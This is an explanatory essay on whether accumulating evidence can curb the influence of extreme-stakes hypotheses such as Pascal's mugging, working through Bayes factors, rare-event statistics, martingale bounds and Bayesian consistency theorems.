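# Can More Observation Tame Decisions Driven by Extreme-Stakes Hypotheses?

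## Extreme-stakes hypotheses and what it means to tame them

An extreme-stakes hypothesis is a claim that an agent considers almost certainly false but that would, if true, make an enormous difference to the payoff of a choice the agent faces. Examples include a stranger's promise of astronomical riches in return for a wallet and the possibility that a new physics experiment will destroy the Earth. Such hypotheses are a problem for decision theory because, on the standard account of rational choice, an agent multiplies each payoff by its probability. For any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the product decisive. An agent that follows this rule can therefore end up basing its decisions on claims it considers almost certainly false.

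Philosophers have mostly debated whether it is rational to let extreme-stakes hypotheses drive decisions. A narrower question is whether evidence can stop them from doing so. If a hypothesis is false, observation should count against it, and its influence on an agent's decisions should shrink as the agent keeps observing. This happens in some cases but is impossible in others, and telling them apart takes some probability theory and statistics as well as decision theory.

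### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Instrumental rationality means choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. The theory uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and a probability function, which gives each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. It says an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, the bet has an expected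 utility of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0, so that person should bet.

Utility need not be proportional to money. A person's tenth million usually matters less to them than their first, and the utility function already accounts for this. A payoff of 10¹⁵ units of utility is therefore 10¹⁵ times as good as a payoff of one unit, with no further discount for diminishing returns.

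Bayes' rule governs how the probabilities change when evidence comes in. The agent's probability for a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) applies the theorem to a randomly chosen American, J. Doe, who was alive on January 1, 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day died during the year, so the prior odds of Doe's death were roughly 0.0088. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that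 Doe was in this age group gives a Bayes factor of about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor raises them to about 0.089, a probability of 8.2%.

For a very improbable hypothesis, odds and probability are almost the same number (a probability of one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999), so evidence with a Bayes factor of one tenth cuts the probability to about a tenth of its earlier value. Evidence that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged, however much of it the agent collects.

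### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The problem goes back to Pascal's wager, which comes from the notes Blaise Pascal left at his death in 1662. Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that a person should still wager for God because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. In Hájek and Jackson's reconstruction, a believer's expected utility is p × ∞ plus something finite, where p is the probability that God exists, so it is infinite for every p above zero.

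Evidence is nearly useless when the possible payoff is infinite. Dividing p by a billion still leaves an infinite product, so an agent could study the question for a lifetime, grow steadily more sceptical, and have exactly as much reason to wager as before. Infinite utility also undermines the argument for wagering. Hájek and Jackson point out that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager also has infinite expected utility, as does someone who decides by a lottery with a million tickets. Standard expected utility theory avoids the difficulty by allowing only finite utilities, and many philosophers have been content to leave the wager outside it.

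Pascal's mugging removes that way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, posed it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Someone demands five dollars and threatens that otherwise they will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, the number is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, it is a tower of exponents that many threes tall, and the threat uses four. Yudkowsky was concerned with formal versions of Occam's razor, which set the prior of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Writing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the prior shrinks. He imagined an AI built on such a prior. A human would dismiss the threat, but it could outweigh everything else in the AI's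 calculations.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to write out. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a business deal. Pascal turns down several offers of money. He rejects the largest, 20,000 livres, partly because he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that the man both has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values happy days in proportion to their number, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

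Every quantity in that story is finite, as the mugger points out. This matters mainly for the value of evidence. If Pascal's probability had been a thousand times lower, the same offer would have been worth a tenth of a happy day, and he would have kept his money. So evidence that lowers the probability enough can change his decision, at least when the size of the offer is fixed, though a mugger can always raise it.

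Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Fanaticism, as Hájek and Jackson define it, is the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller good for sure. This follows from steps that look sensible, though it sounds absurd. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a person with one year to live. The devil offers them ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Ten trades give ten billion years with a probability of about 0.99. Some 50,000 trades give 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die at once. It is hard to say at which trade they should have stopped.

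Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism brings severe problems. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is less sure. He finds that the general principles behind two of the leading arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, while restricted versions of the same principles support it, and he calls the situation "unstable". Proposed ways to avoid fanaticism, such as capping utility or rounding small probabilities down to zero, are just as disputed. This is one reason to ask how far an agent could get by keeping the ordinary theory and gathering more evidence.

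### Influence, taming and a running example

The *influence* of a hypothesis on a decision is the hypothesis's current probability multiplied by the difference in payoff between the available acts if it is true. In Bostrom's story, the influence is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days. The definition treats promises and threats alike because it uses only the difference in payoff between paying and refusing.

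Evidence *tames* a hypothesis when the hypothesis's influence falls below the ordinary stakes of the decision and stays there. The ordinary stakes are what the agent would gain or lose by the choice if the hypothesis were false. For Pascal, they are the contents of his wallet. The influence must stay low because the agent's probability for the hypothesis may drop after one observation and recover after the next, in which case the hypothesis can still take over the agent's decisions.

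In the example used throughout, an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains 10¹⁵ units of utility by acting. The agent also loses 1 unit by acting, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The influence of the hypothesis is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ units, a billion times the loss from acting, so an expected utility maximiser acts.

The example can also be reversed, so that acting brings an ordinary benefit of 1 unit and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹⁵ units. The influence is again 10⁹ units, but it now weighs against acting, so the agent gives up a nearly certain benefit to avoid a loss it does not expect.

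| Decision | Payoff if the hypothesis is true | Payoff if it is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: act | 10¹⁵ − 1 | −1 | 10⁹ − 1 |
| Running example: refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror case: act | 1 − 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 − 10⁹ |
| Mirror case: refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them, and nobody calls them fanatics. The example is odd because of its payoff rather than its probability. But an enormous payoff doesn't require magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the Seventh Dimension with plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting.

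Milder versions of the mirror case are familiar. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough during the COVID-19 pandemic and skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there. The cough is very probably an allergy, so her sacrifice is very probably pointless, but most people would still think she chose well. Particle physics has more extreme cases. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven or the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might threaten humanity. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would destroy the planet, and criticizes how few people have tried to answer the obvious question of how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

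### Looking harder before acting

Gathering more evidence before acting seems like an easy remedy for a careful agent. Kayla could take a test. Physicists sometimes rebut a doomsday mechanism by showing that it would also have produced effects that people should almost certainly have observed by now, but have not. Pascal could have asked the mugger for a small miracle as proof, but in Bostrom's telling he doesn't get the chance. The mugger offers his pale face and black clothes as signs of his origins, promises to deliver tomorrow, and hurries off to an appointment. One might suspect that Pascal gives up his wallet largely because he is rushed, and that he would have kept it if he'd had a week to make enquiries.

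That hope runs together three questions: whether belief in the hypothesis falls, whether its influence falls, and whether the decision changes.

An agent's probability for an extreme-stakes hypothesis can fall a long way without changing its decision. Suppose that in the running example the agent investigates, and its probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion. In most enquiries that would be an overwhelming result. But the influence is still 10⁶ units against a cost of 1, so the agent acts as before. Taming the hypothesis would take a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, and we can calculate whether any realistic investigation could supply that much evidence.

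A hypothesis can also gain influence while the agent's belief in it falls, because evidence sometimes bears on the payoff as well as the probability. For example, the agent's enquiries might make the hypothesis ten times less probable but also reveal that the reward, if there is one, would be 10¹⁷ units rather than 10¹⁵. The hypothesis's influence would then rise tenfold, to 10¹⁰. A theorem guaranteeing that beliefs will approach the truth does not by itself rule this out.

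Finally, the decision depends on the combined influence of all the hypotheses. Hájek and Jackson mention a reply to the mugging on which every mugger has a counterpart who would reward Pascal just as richly for refusing. If the two are equally probable, their influences cancel and Pascal keeps his wallet, although he has tamed neither hypothesis. As Yudkowsky saw, unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the small remainder dominates. With the numbers of the running example, a rival hypothesis that is less probable by one part in a million leaves a remainder of 1,000 units, a thousand times the cost of acting. Weak evidence in either direction could then reverse the agent's decision while both influences stayed close to a billion.

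## How much evidence offsets a very large payoff

To stop the hypothesis in the running example from driving its decisions, the agent needs evidence with a total Bayes factor of about 10⁹ against it. Collecting that much evidence could take an afternoon or millions of years, or it could be impossible, depending on what the hypothesis predicts about things the agent can observe.

### Evidence that accumulates at a steady rate

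Suppose a signal appears in half of all observations if the hypothesis is true, and never if it is false. Each observation without the signal halves the odds. Thirty such observations in a row cut the odds by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which is just enough.

The number of observations needed to offset a payoff grows with the logarithm of its size, so larger payoffs delay this agent only slightly. If the payoff were a thousand times larger, the agent would need ten more observations, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A payoff of 10¹⁰⁰ units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would take 313 observations in all.

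Most evidence is less regular than this, so the general formula uses an average. Let q(x) be the probability of an observation x if the hypothesis is false, and h(x) its probability if the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is in fact false, each observation adds, on average,

D = Σ q(x) ln[q(x) / h(x)]

to the logarithm of the odds against it. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. For independent observations, the agent needs roughly

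n ≈ ln(influence ÷ ordinary stakes) / D.

In the signal example, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and ln(10⁹) is 20.7, so dividing 20.7 by 0.69 gives 30 again. If the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the coin is really fair, D is only 0.02 and the agent needs about 1,000 tosses. If the hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent needs only about 41. These numbers are averages. After 1,000 tosses in the 60% case, the Bayes factor could easily be several hundred times larger or smaller than 10⁹ by chance.

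D is also the exponential rate per round at which a gambler's wealth can grow, an interpretation that *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) traces to a 1956 report by J. L. Kelly Jr. The gambler knows the true probabilities and bets against someone whose odds come from the false hypothesis. Taming a hypothesis takes about as long as that gambler would need to turn $1 into $1 billion.

People come across evidence nearly as strong as a Bayes factor of a billion all the time. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger has that name are at best one to a million, and after hearing it the listener would probably bet on it at 20 to 1. Hearing the name therefore had a Bayes factor of about 20 million, which is about 24 doublings of the odds, compared with the 30 needed in the running example.

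Xu's listener, though, only has to move from very doubtful to fairly sure. Moving from very doubtful to a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is harder, because the agent must also rule out nearly every way in which its evidence could be faulty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent's detector is broken and gives clean readings whether or not the hypothesis is true. However many clean readings the agent collects, they remain at least a thousandth as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 1,000, and the influence can't fall below about a million units.

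*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through several such cases, including one about a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots were contaminated by workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95% probable. Further positives lower that probability, eventually back to 50%, because they increasingly suggest that the pot is contaminated. Without contamination, 20 positives would have given odds of more than 20 million to one in favor of Britain.

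The effect can be very large in engineering. Some cryptographic software checks whether a number is prime by repeating a fallible test many times. Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses of these tests leave out rare computing errors and so underestimate the rate of wrong answers by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

An agent can lower this floor by using different kinds of detector. Four detectors that each fail independently one time in a thousand would bring it to 10⁻¹², but then the agent has to be extremely sure that the failures are independent. A detector that becomes less accurate but not useless when it fails is a smaller problem. Gunn and colleagues note that confidence then dips for a while before climbing again, more slowly.

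### Rare events that have not happened

Often the only evidence against a danger is that it has not happened yet. Take a version of the mirror case in which the agent can act many times. Each time, it gains 1 unit and runs some fixed but unknown chance, p, of a catastrophe that costs 10¹⁵ units. If the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n trials without a catastrophe its probability of one on the next trial is

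∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he used 1,826,213 recorded sunrises, about 5,000 years' worth, and got a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

After n clean trials, the influence of the catastrophe on the next decision is 10¹⁵/(n + 2) units, so it takes about 10¹⁵ clean trials to bring it below 1. At one trial per second, that is 32 million years, and every trial carries the risk the agent is trying to measure. A payoff a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as many trials, whereas the agent with the signal needed ten more. Starting from a lower probability hardly helps, because a prior of the same family with a mean of one in a million is equivalent to having already seen about a million clean trials, which is negligible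 compared with 10¹⁵.

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives the rule by finding the frequency p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no events. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies the rule to a new contrast agent for medical imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the bound is 1.8%. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the clean record cannot rule out a tenfold increase in risk.

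Self-driving cars illustrate this for a danger that is already rare. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites a RAND Corporation analysis that found a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is a hundred times safer would take 27.5 billion miles. Prior knowledge can change these figures, but not by orders of magnitude. Under the paper's own method, showing that the cars are at least as safe takes 69 million miles if we start out 90% confident that they are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if we start out 10% confident.

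An expected utility maximiser should use the average of its posterior rather than the 95% bound. Winkler and colleagues illustrate why with Casey, a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. If doctors had cautiously used the 95% bound, given by the rule of three, as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the posterior average gave 5.3%. The bound made the disorder look less likely because it overstated the rate of false alarms.

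Winkler and colleagues found that priors statisticians commonly regard as neutral gave very different answers for the contrast agent, because they put different amounts of weight near zero. All the priors in that family still make the average fall in proportion to 1/n in the long run. For it to fall faster, the prior must give some probability to the event being impossible.

In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave a prior probability of one half to the claim that exceptions never occur, and spread the other half uniformly over the possible frequencies. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) sets out his method and corrects a slip in his formula. After n trials without an exception, the Bayes factor in favour of "never" is n + 1. The probability of an exception on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)², because an exception must be possible, which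 has probability 1/(n + 2), and must then occur, which has the same probability. The number of trials needed therefore grows with the square root of the stakes. For a loss of 10¹⁵ units, it is about 32 million, which would take one year at a trial per second. If the number grew in proportion to the stakes, the trials would take 32 million years. If the agent began with only a one-in-a-million probability that the catastrophe was possible, about 32,000 trials would be enough.

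| Evidence against the hypothesis | Observations to tame a payoff of 10¹⁵ | Observations to tame a payoff of 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Each observation halves the odds, prior of one in a million | 30 | 40 |
| No event so far, uniform prior on its frequency | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| No event so far, probability ½ that it is impossible | 32 million | 1 billion |
| No event so far, probability 0.999999 that it is impossible | 32,000 | 1 million |

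The improvement depends on the uniform spread, which implies that a catastrophe, if one can happen, is likely to happen early. If the agent instead expects such a catastrophe about once in α trials, Wagenmakers and colleagues' more general formula gives a Bayes factor of only n/α + 1. With α at a trillion, a million clean trials give a Bayes factor of 1.000001. Engineers face the same difficulty with safety-critical systems, because even an extensive record cannot distinguish a system with no design faults from one whose faults very rarely cause a failure (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

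### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

In the limit, the hypothesis and its rivals make identical predictions about everything the agent can observe. Every observation then has a Bayes factor of 1, D is zero, and more observations do not change the hypothesis's influence. For example, a mugger who hides his magic powers from outside the Matrix looks exactly like a mugger without any. Hypotheses about the remote future can have the same problem, because the observations that would settle them come far too late.

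Extra assumptions can sometimes connect the unseen part of a hypothesis to something observable. Suppose the agent thinks a person with such powers would be 99.9% likely to perform a small miracle on request. It asks, and nothing happens. An ordinary fraud would certainly have failed, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 against the mugger. In the running example, this reduces the influence from 10⁹ to 10⁶ units.

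It cannot drop any further this way, because the mugger might have the powers and refuse to show them, and asking a hundred more times does not make that less likely. In general, we can divide an extreme-stakes hypothesis into a part that the agent can test and a part that it cannot. Evidence can eliminate the testable part, but the hypothesis's influence never falls much below the prior probability of the untestable part multiplied by its payoff. To tame the mugger, the agent would have had to give hidden powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ before it asked for anything, so the limit on the mugger's influence would come mostly from the agent's prior rather than from the evidence.

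Gunn and colleagues' pot example shows the same limit in a different way. Once the laboratory is sure that the pot is contaminated, further tests reveal nothing about where it came from. But if 80% of contaminated pots are British, the probability of a British origin settles at 80% instead of 50%. The tests detect only contamination, so they change the agent's belief about origin exactly as far as the assumed link between the two allows.

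The value of an auxiliary assumption depends on how well supported it is. When physicists argue that a doomsday mechanism would already have produced visible effects in nature, they assume that natural processes resemble the experiment closely enough. They can study that resemblance independently, but we can do much less to study the habits of beings outside the Matrix. Some claims about the remote future are also partly testable, since evidence about the present universe bears on how long it will stay habitable. That evidence bears much less on whether one person's choice today will affect the remote future.

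### Infinite payoffs

When a hypothesis has an infinite payoff, as in Pascal's wager, no finite Bayes factor against it can stop it from dominating an agent's decisions. Only an observation that would be impossible if the hypothesis were true could do that, and an agent that allows for errors in its own perception will never make such an observation.

Evidence could still matter when several options offer an infinite payoff. Hájek and Jackson think that anyone should prefer a 0.9 chance of infinite utility to a 0.1 chance, although ordinary arithmetic with ∞ makes the two equal. If they are right, an agent has reason to investigate which infinite prospect is most probable, but no evidence would make a finite good outweigh them all. The exception is an agent that gives the infinite payoff an infinitesimal probability, meaning one that is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.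 If that probability is the reciprocal of the payoff, the expected payoff is 1, and halving the probability halves it, as it would with a finite payoff.

Some finite payoffs, like infinite ones, are too large for an agent's evidence to offset. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal did not need an infinite reward to persuade a finite audience. Some member of it has the lowest positive probability that God exists, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person would persuade everyone else. A similar argument applies to evidence, because any agent can make only so many observations. A trillion observations that each halve the odds would give a Bayes factor with about 300 billion digits. But 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in Yudkowsky's threat, is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, and taking its logarithm removes only roughly one of them. Learning at a logarithmic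 rate is therefore fast enough for payoffs of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁰⁰, but not for payoffs on the scale of 3↑↑↑3.

### What the agent should expect before it looks

The calculations so far mostly assume that the hypothesis is false. The agent doesn't know this, and given its own beliefs, it cannot expect evidence to lower the hypothesis's probability on average.

To see why, suppose the agent in the running example has a test that is right 99.9% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. The agent gives a negative result a probability of about 99.9%, and that result would lower its probability for the hypothesis from one in a million to about one in a billion. It gives a positive result a probability of about 0.1%, and that result would raise its probability for the hypothesis to about one in a thousand. The influence will therefore almost certainly fall to about 10⁶ units, but it has a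 small chance of rising to about 10¹². Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average exactly 10⁹, the influence before the test.

This holds for any test. For any possible result E,

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H),

because both sides are the total probability of the hypothesis H. If an agent did expect its probability to be lower on average after looking, it should lower it now. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*, a concept that Jean Ville brought into probability theory in his 1939 thesis, according to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009). The influence is a martingale too, even when the evidence also bears on the size of the payoff, as long as its expected value is finite.

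A short proof in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) shows that the average odds stay the same even if the hypothesis is false. In the example, 999 out of 1,000 tests of a false hypothesis divide the odds by 999, and the one false alarm multiplies them by 999, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. Most agents who keep testing a false hypothesis will see its odds fall sharply, but a few unlucky ones will see them rise enough to keep the average unchanged.

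Ville also found a limit on how often the unlucky cases can occur. By the agent's own probabilities, the chance that its posterior will ever reach k times the prior is at most 1/k, however long it keeps observing. To see why, suppose the agent stops observing as soon as its posterior reaches k times the prior. Its expected posterior still equals the prior. The chance of reaching that level therefore can't exceed 1/k, because those cases alone would then push the average above the prior. In the running example, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever seeing the influence reach 10¹² units, and at most a 2 in a million chance of ever thinking the hypothesis more likely than not.

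The posterior's true chance of reaching k times the prior is often lower than the bound of 1/k. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the gap exactly. For a martingale, the gap comes from paths that jump well past the threshold and from paths that never reach it but keep some value. The 99.9% test has both. The bound on the posterior's chance of reaching 100 times the prior is 1%, but the chance with one test is only about 0.1%, because a positive result raises the posterior to almost 1,000 times the prior.

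Evidence can also lead an agent to dismiss a true hypothesis. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) includes the matching bound: if a hypothesis is true, the probability that its Bayes factor ever falls to B or below is at most B. (If the hypothesis covers effects of many sizes, the bound holds on average across them, and the probability can be higher for small effects.) An agent that stops worrying once the Bayes factor reaches 10⁻⁹ therefore has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of dismissing the hypothesis if it is true. With a prior of one in a million, the probability that the hypothesis is true and the agent dismisses it is at most 10⁻¹⁵. For a payoff of 10¹⁵, the expected loss from this mistake is at most 1 unit, the same as the ordinary cost of acting.

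The agent can also use the 1/k bound to decide how much evidence to collect to keep the hypothesis tamed. After 30 halvings, the influence is only just below 1 unit and might rise again. After 40, it is below a thousandth of a unit, and the agent can be 99.9% confident that it will never return to 1.

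## What Bayesian convergence theorems guarantee about beliefs

The calculations above went case by case because the number of observations needed to tame a hypothesis depends on what it predicts. Probability theory also has general theorems showing that, under certain conditions, an agent's beliefs approach the truth from almost any starting point. Consistency theorems compare the agent's beliefs with the truth. Merging theorems compare its forecasts with those of another agent, or with the process that generates the data. The conditions of both kinds matter a great deal when a decision depends on hypotheses the agent thinks almost certainly false.

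### Doob's theorem

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem in the late 1940s. It concerns an agent with a prior over hypotheses, each of which gives a probability distribution for a single observation. The agent then sees independent observations drawn from the true distribution.

Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, sets out the other conditions. Different hypotheses must give different distributions (identifiability). The hypotheses and the possible observations must each form a Borel subset of a complete separable metric space, and the probability of any event must vary measurably with the hypothesis. Ordinary statistical models meet these last two technical requirements. Under these conditions, the posterior is consistent on a set of hypotheses with a total prior probability of 1. This means that if any hypothesis in that set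 is true, then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it (all the hypotheses within some small distance) approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

The proof uses the fact that the agent's probability for any claim is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. If the probability swung between 0.3 and 0.6 forever, a gambler could buy bets on the claim at 0.3, sell them at 0.6, and make an unlimited profit at odds the agent considers fair. The agent gives such a winning streak a probability of zero. The limit is the probability the agent would give the claim after seeing the whole infinite series of observations. That series would determine which hypothesis is true, because the frequency of every outcome converges to its true probability and only one hypothesis fits all the frequencies. The limit is therefore 1 for a true claim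 and 0 for a false one. According to Miller, the difficult part is showing that the truth is a measurable function of the data.

This helps an agent that faces a single extreme-stakes hypothesis with a fixed, finite payoff. If evidence drives the probability of that hypothesis to zero, its influence on the agent's decisions also goes to zero.

The theorem allows exceptions, as long as the prior gives them a combined probability of zero. If the agent has a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses and gives each a positive probability, none of them can be an exception. But many statistical models have a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, and a typical prior gives each individual bias a probability of zero. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent would learn any particular one. Critics have pointed out that the theorem applies even to a prior that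 puts all its probability on one hypothesis, in which case all the others are exceptions. Miller thinks this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior leaves only a tiny set of exceptions when each hypothesis can be specified by finitely many numbers. He accepts that the set can be very large when specifying a hypothesis takes infinitely many.

How much the exceptions matter depends on what the prior represents. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman called the theorem "completely satisfactory" if nature picks the true hypothesis at random and the agent knows the probabilities. If the truth is fixed and the agent chose its prior partly for convenience, the agent needs to know where its method fails.

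### Priors that converge to the wrong answer

With finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. Freedman showed that for any true distribution over infinitely many outcomes, and any false one, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but makes the agent become certain of the false distribution.

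A simplified case shows how this can happen. Someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and reports only how many tosses it took. The agent gives half its prior probability to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, and spreads the other half over an infinite list of hypotheses. The m-th hypothesis on the list is nearly right about waits of up to m tosses, but makes longer waits too improbable by a factor of e^(2^m), which is about 10⁴⁴⁵ for the tenth. The list therefore contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, but the closer ones make larger errors about the waits they get wrong.

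The quarter-heads hypothesis has a divergence D from the truth of about 0.29, so it loses that much to the truth per report on average, while every hypothesis on the list loses at least 0.68. A hypothesis far down the list fits the reports well until the first very long wait. But if the prior probabilities fall steeply enough, in proportion to e^(−4^m), no such hypothesis can gain enough support before that wait to overcome its low prior. The agent therefore becomes certain that a fair coin lands heads a quarter of the time.

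Freedman traced such failures to "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails". Finite data cover only finitely many outcomes, so the agent's beliefs about the rest must come from the prior. This weakness matters for extreme-stakes hypotheses because they are often about outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, report that these failures are typical in one mathematical sense. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the agent learns the truth form a meagre set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, thinks the only justifiable conclusion is that Doob's theorem lacks a condition that would exclude the bad priors.

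Many Bayesians replied to Freedman that nobody would use a prior like his, so he and Persi Diaconis looked at priors that practising statisticians had proposed. In one example, an agent estimates an unknown quantity from repeated measurements with symmetric errors. It doesn't know the distribution of the errors, so it uses a Dirichlet prior, a popular choice for unknown distributions, based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the agent's estimate never settles, even though averaging the measurements would give the right answer. After many measurements, the estimate has a probability of about one half of being near a particular wrong value, and the same probability of being near another wrong value on the opposite side of the true one.

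In effect, the agent is fitting a Cauchy curve to errors that don't follow one. Suppose the true value is 0 and each measurement is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The best-fitting Cauchy curves are centred at about 1.73 and −1.73, and small chance imbalances in the data move the estimate from one to the other. Such an agent could repeatedly dismiss a hypothesis and return to it without ever taming it.

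Diaconis and Freedman conclude that the data overwhelm the details of the prior in smooth problems with few unknowns, but that with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

### Learning at an exponential rate

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published conditions that exclude these failures, and *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) gives a short proof that they work. For every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose D from the truth is below ε. There must also be a series of statistical tests that distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero as data accumulate. Then, for some β > 0, the posterior probability outside the neighbourhood eventually stays below e^(−βn) after n observations.

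That posterior probability is a fraction. Its numerator is the prior-weighted average likelihood of the data over the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, and its denominator is the same average over all hypotheses. When both are divided by the likelihood of the data under the truth, the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential, because the first condition ensures that some hypotheses with positive prior probability fit the data almost as well per observation as the truth does. The tests ensure that the numerator shrinks exponentially, so the fraction tends to zero. The prior in the coin example fails the first condition, because none of its hypotheses has a D below about 0.29.

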